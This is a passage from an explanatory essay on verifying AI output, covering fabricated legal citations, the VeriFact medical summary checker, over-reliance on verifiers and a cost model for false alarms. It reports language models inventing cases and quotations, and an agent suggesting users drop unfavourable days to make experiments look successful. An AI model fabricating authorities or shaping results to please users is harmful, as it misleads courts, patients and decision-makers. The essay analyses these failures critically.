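The cost rises sharply from the first row to the last. In *Mata*, the lookup would have found only part of the problem. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists 10 fabricated cases, 1 false quotation and 7 misrepresented cases in the *Mata* brief. A program could also catch many false quotations by searching the text of the cited decision, but someone has to read a case to tell whether a brief misrepresents it.

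The output of legal research tools still needs verification, even when the tools retrieve real documents. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better. The strongest models now also make subtler errors. In tests of AI-written briefs cited by Hicks, they sometimes gave up points that the client didn't need to concede, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside.

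By the simple rule, everyone who files a brief should look up every citation, since a lookup takes seconds and a fabricated case can waste days of a court's time, but many people evidently don't. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that Charlotin's database had 712 decisions about hallucinated material in late December 2025. Hicks puts the count at more than 2,000 in mid-November 2026, with more than 800 involving licensed lawyers. The increase partly reflects wider use of AI and perhaps more alert judges. The count can't give an error rate, because it includes only the errors that somebody noticed and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

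*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64 of 100 UK incidents as involving people who represented themselves and 18 as involving lawyers. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI. Still, leaving the final check to a responsible professional doesn't help litigants who have no lawyer.

A recent case involving the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, shows both the value and the limits of looking up citations. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes from the judgment. A senior prosecutor's written reasons for continuing to prosecute a child referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*, which doesn't exist. The prosecutor later said the citation was a mistake for *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords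 decision. The child's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* didn't contain the legal principles the prosecutor had drawn from it.

A lookup would have flagged *R v J* in seconds, but it would have passed *R v JTB* without showing whether the decision supported the principles at issue. The judges called the episode "unsatisfactory" but still ruled for the CPS, because the question was whether the principles were wrong in law, and they rejected the criticisms. A false citation can accompany a legally sound claim. The harm here was an extra argument, a witness statement and some of the court's time.

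The court didn't say how the false citation arose, so AI may not have been involved. In July, however, the CPS admitted that it had put AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. The fabrications were discovered before the hearing and didn't affect the judgment.

Courts are starting to require the check. UNC Law Library reports an amendment to court rules requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule makes the duty clear, but lawyers already had good reasons not to cite invented cases. Running the lookup automatically in the software people use to write or submit briefs would probably be more effective. A person would still have to review flagged citations, since a genuine case may be missing from the database.

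### Medicine: VeriFact

Discharge summaries are much harder to check than citations. A summary of a hospital stay may draw on hundreds of notes, and an error can affect the patient's treatment for years. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system that compares such a summary with the patient's own record:

1. A language model splits the summary into statements, either whole sentences or smaller claims.
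2. The system splits the notes in the patient's record in the same way and stores each fact with its date, the type of note and the type of author.
3. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts.
4. A judge model labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason.

One machine-written summary said that doctors had intubated a 77-year-old man because his septic shock was getting worse, but the notes showed that the intubation was for a procedure. VeriFact marked the statement as not supported. Both the shock and the intubation were real, so a doctor skimming the summary could easily have missed the error.

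To test the system, Chung and colleagues had three clinicians label each of 13,290 statements about 100 patients. The majority verdict became the standard, and further clinicians settled the statements on which all three disagreed. These are the results for summaries written by a language model, using VeriFact's best settings:

| Unit checked | VeriFact's agreement with the standard | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
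|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Smaller claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact may check facts better than the average clinician. However, the comparison favours VeriFact because it is compared with a majority verdict, which removes many individual mistakes, while clinicians are compared with each other, so the mistakes of both reduce their agreement. A rough correction is to assume that there are only two possible verdicts and that clinicians err independently. Two clinicians who agree on 88.5% of the smaller claims would then each be right about 94% of the time, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. For whole sentences, the clinicians' figure is about 92%, close to VeriFact's. It is probably fairer to call VeriFact roughly comparable to a single clinician.

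Clinicians also disagreed most about the most important statements, those that at least one of the three marked as not supported. Agreement on these was only 31% to 34%. A two-to-one split gives about 33%, so the three apparently seldom agreed that a statement was unsupported. Because the clinicians don't agree on what the errors are, it is hard to know how many a verifier catches.

The labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgment. At that rate, one clinician would need over an hour to check the 30 statements in the summary about the 77-year-old man, and might write a new summary in less time. Checking every claim by hand is therefore not feasible for routine summaries, which is the best argument for an automatic verifier.

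VeriFact also has drawbacks. A doctor who edits a machine-written draft may add something the patient said at the bedside, which VeriFact will flag because it isn't in the record. In summaries written entirely by doctors, which contain a lot of such information, agreement on the smaller claims was 79.2%, even when the two negative labels were counted as one. VeriFact also treats the record as true. If an old note contains a wrong diagnosis that a later note corrects, VeriFact may retrieve the old note and use it to support a false statement.

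It can't detect omissions either, because it checks only what the summary contains. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that notes written by tools that listen to consultations did especially poorly on thoroughness. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a way to test for missing facts. Clinicians list the most important facts of a case, and several models vote on whether the summary includes each one. Cohen's kappa for agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 0.81 for the models and 0.67 for a single expert. Because clinicians have to write the list, the method is better suited to testing a system on sample cases than to checking every patient's summary.

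The VeriFact study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the final data, with 13,070 statements and results from newer judge models. All the records come from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and they lack many of the notes found in a full record. The study used stored records, so it measured how well verdicts agree, not how much harm a hospital would avoid. A hospital therefore has a reasonable idea of what the check costs but has to guess at *H*.

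### Do people still check once a tool has?

A verifier saves a doctor's time only if the doctor trusts some of its verdicts. VeriFact marked 27 of the 30 statements about the 77-year-old man as supported. A doctor who checks only the other 3 saves about an hour but will miss any error among the 27. The danger is that people rely on the tool more than its error rate justifies.

There is little direct evidence on how a verifier's verdicts affect people's own checking. Chung and colleagues tested whether VeriFact's verdicts were right, not how carefully doctors read a summary after seeing them. The closest experimental evidence comes from DeepFact, where specialists sometimes replaced a correct verdict with an agent's incorrect one, although their accuracy rose overall. These specialists had a financial incentive to be careful, so a busy doctor or support worker might do worse.

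In a court case described in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, believed the result was accurate, and filed it without reading it through. Seven quotations in the filed brief still either didn't appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI. One case can't show how common this mistake is, but asking for corrections could understandably feel like checking the brief.

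A correct verdict can also make a bad conclusion more convincing. Every number in a formal report from Meta's agent comes from tested code, but some users asked the agent to find a seven-day period in which their experiment looked successful, or a reason to leave out an inconvenient day. In several sessions, the agent suggested removing days with unfavourable results. Each figure could be correct while the conclusion was wrong, because anyone who tries enough periods will find a good one by chance. Meta now audits completed sessions for such requests, because checking the figures would not reveal them.

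Researchers could measure over-reliance directly by planting errors in a set of summaries, giving the same summaries to two groups of doctors, and showing only one group a label that says a tool verified the text. If the group with the label missed many more errors, the tool would be doing less good than its accuracy suggests. A shop could run a smaller version of this test by adding replies with known errors to the queue that its staff review.

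### Adding the cost of false alarms

The simple rule assumes that a verifier catches every false claim and never flags a true one. Let *c* and *r* again be the shares of false and true claims that it flags, and let *w* be the cost of dealing with one flag. A check is then worth doing when

*q* × *c* × *H* > *k* + (*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *r*) × *w*

A verifier is worth its cost when the harm it prevents on average exceeds the cost of running it plus the cost of dealing with its flags, whether right or wrong.

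Suppose 1% of the support agent's replies are false. The verifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, as the NatWest filters might. Running it costs 0.3 cents per reply, and each flag takes $1 worth of staff time. The total is about 6.2 cents per reply, 5.9 cents of it for handling flags, so the check is worthwhile only if a false reply does more than about $6.50 of harm. Counting only the cost of running the verifier would have put that threshold at about 30 cents.

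This weakens the case for checking everything with a language model. At these rates, checking a million replies would cost about $3,000 and produce 59,000 flags, which would cost another $59,000 in staff time. A cheaper judge model would therefore barely change the total, but cutting wrong flags from 5% to 1% would lower the threshold from about $6.50 to about $2.40.

The shop can also make flags cheaper to handle. If a program first checks each flagged delivery date or refund against the order database and settles it for one cent, the threshold falls to about 38 cents. Staff would then see only the flags that the program can't settle from the records. Some of these would still be expensive to handle, but they would include the recalls and disputed policies where a person's judgment is worth the cost.

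The value of *q* will change as well. If a better model makes one false statement per 1,000 replies instead of ten, and the verifier stays the same, the threshold when staff handle every flag rises from about $6.50 to about $57. A check that was worth having last year may then cost more than it saves, except for the most harmful errors. The shop can keep its estimate current by having someone examine a random sample of all replies each month, including those the verifier passed, because any errors it missed are among them.
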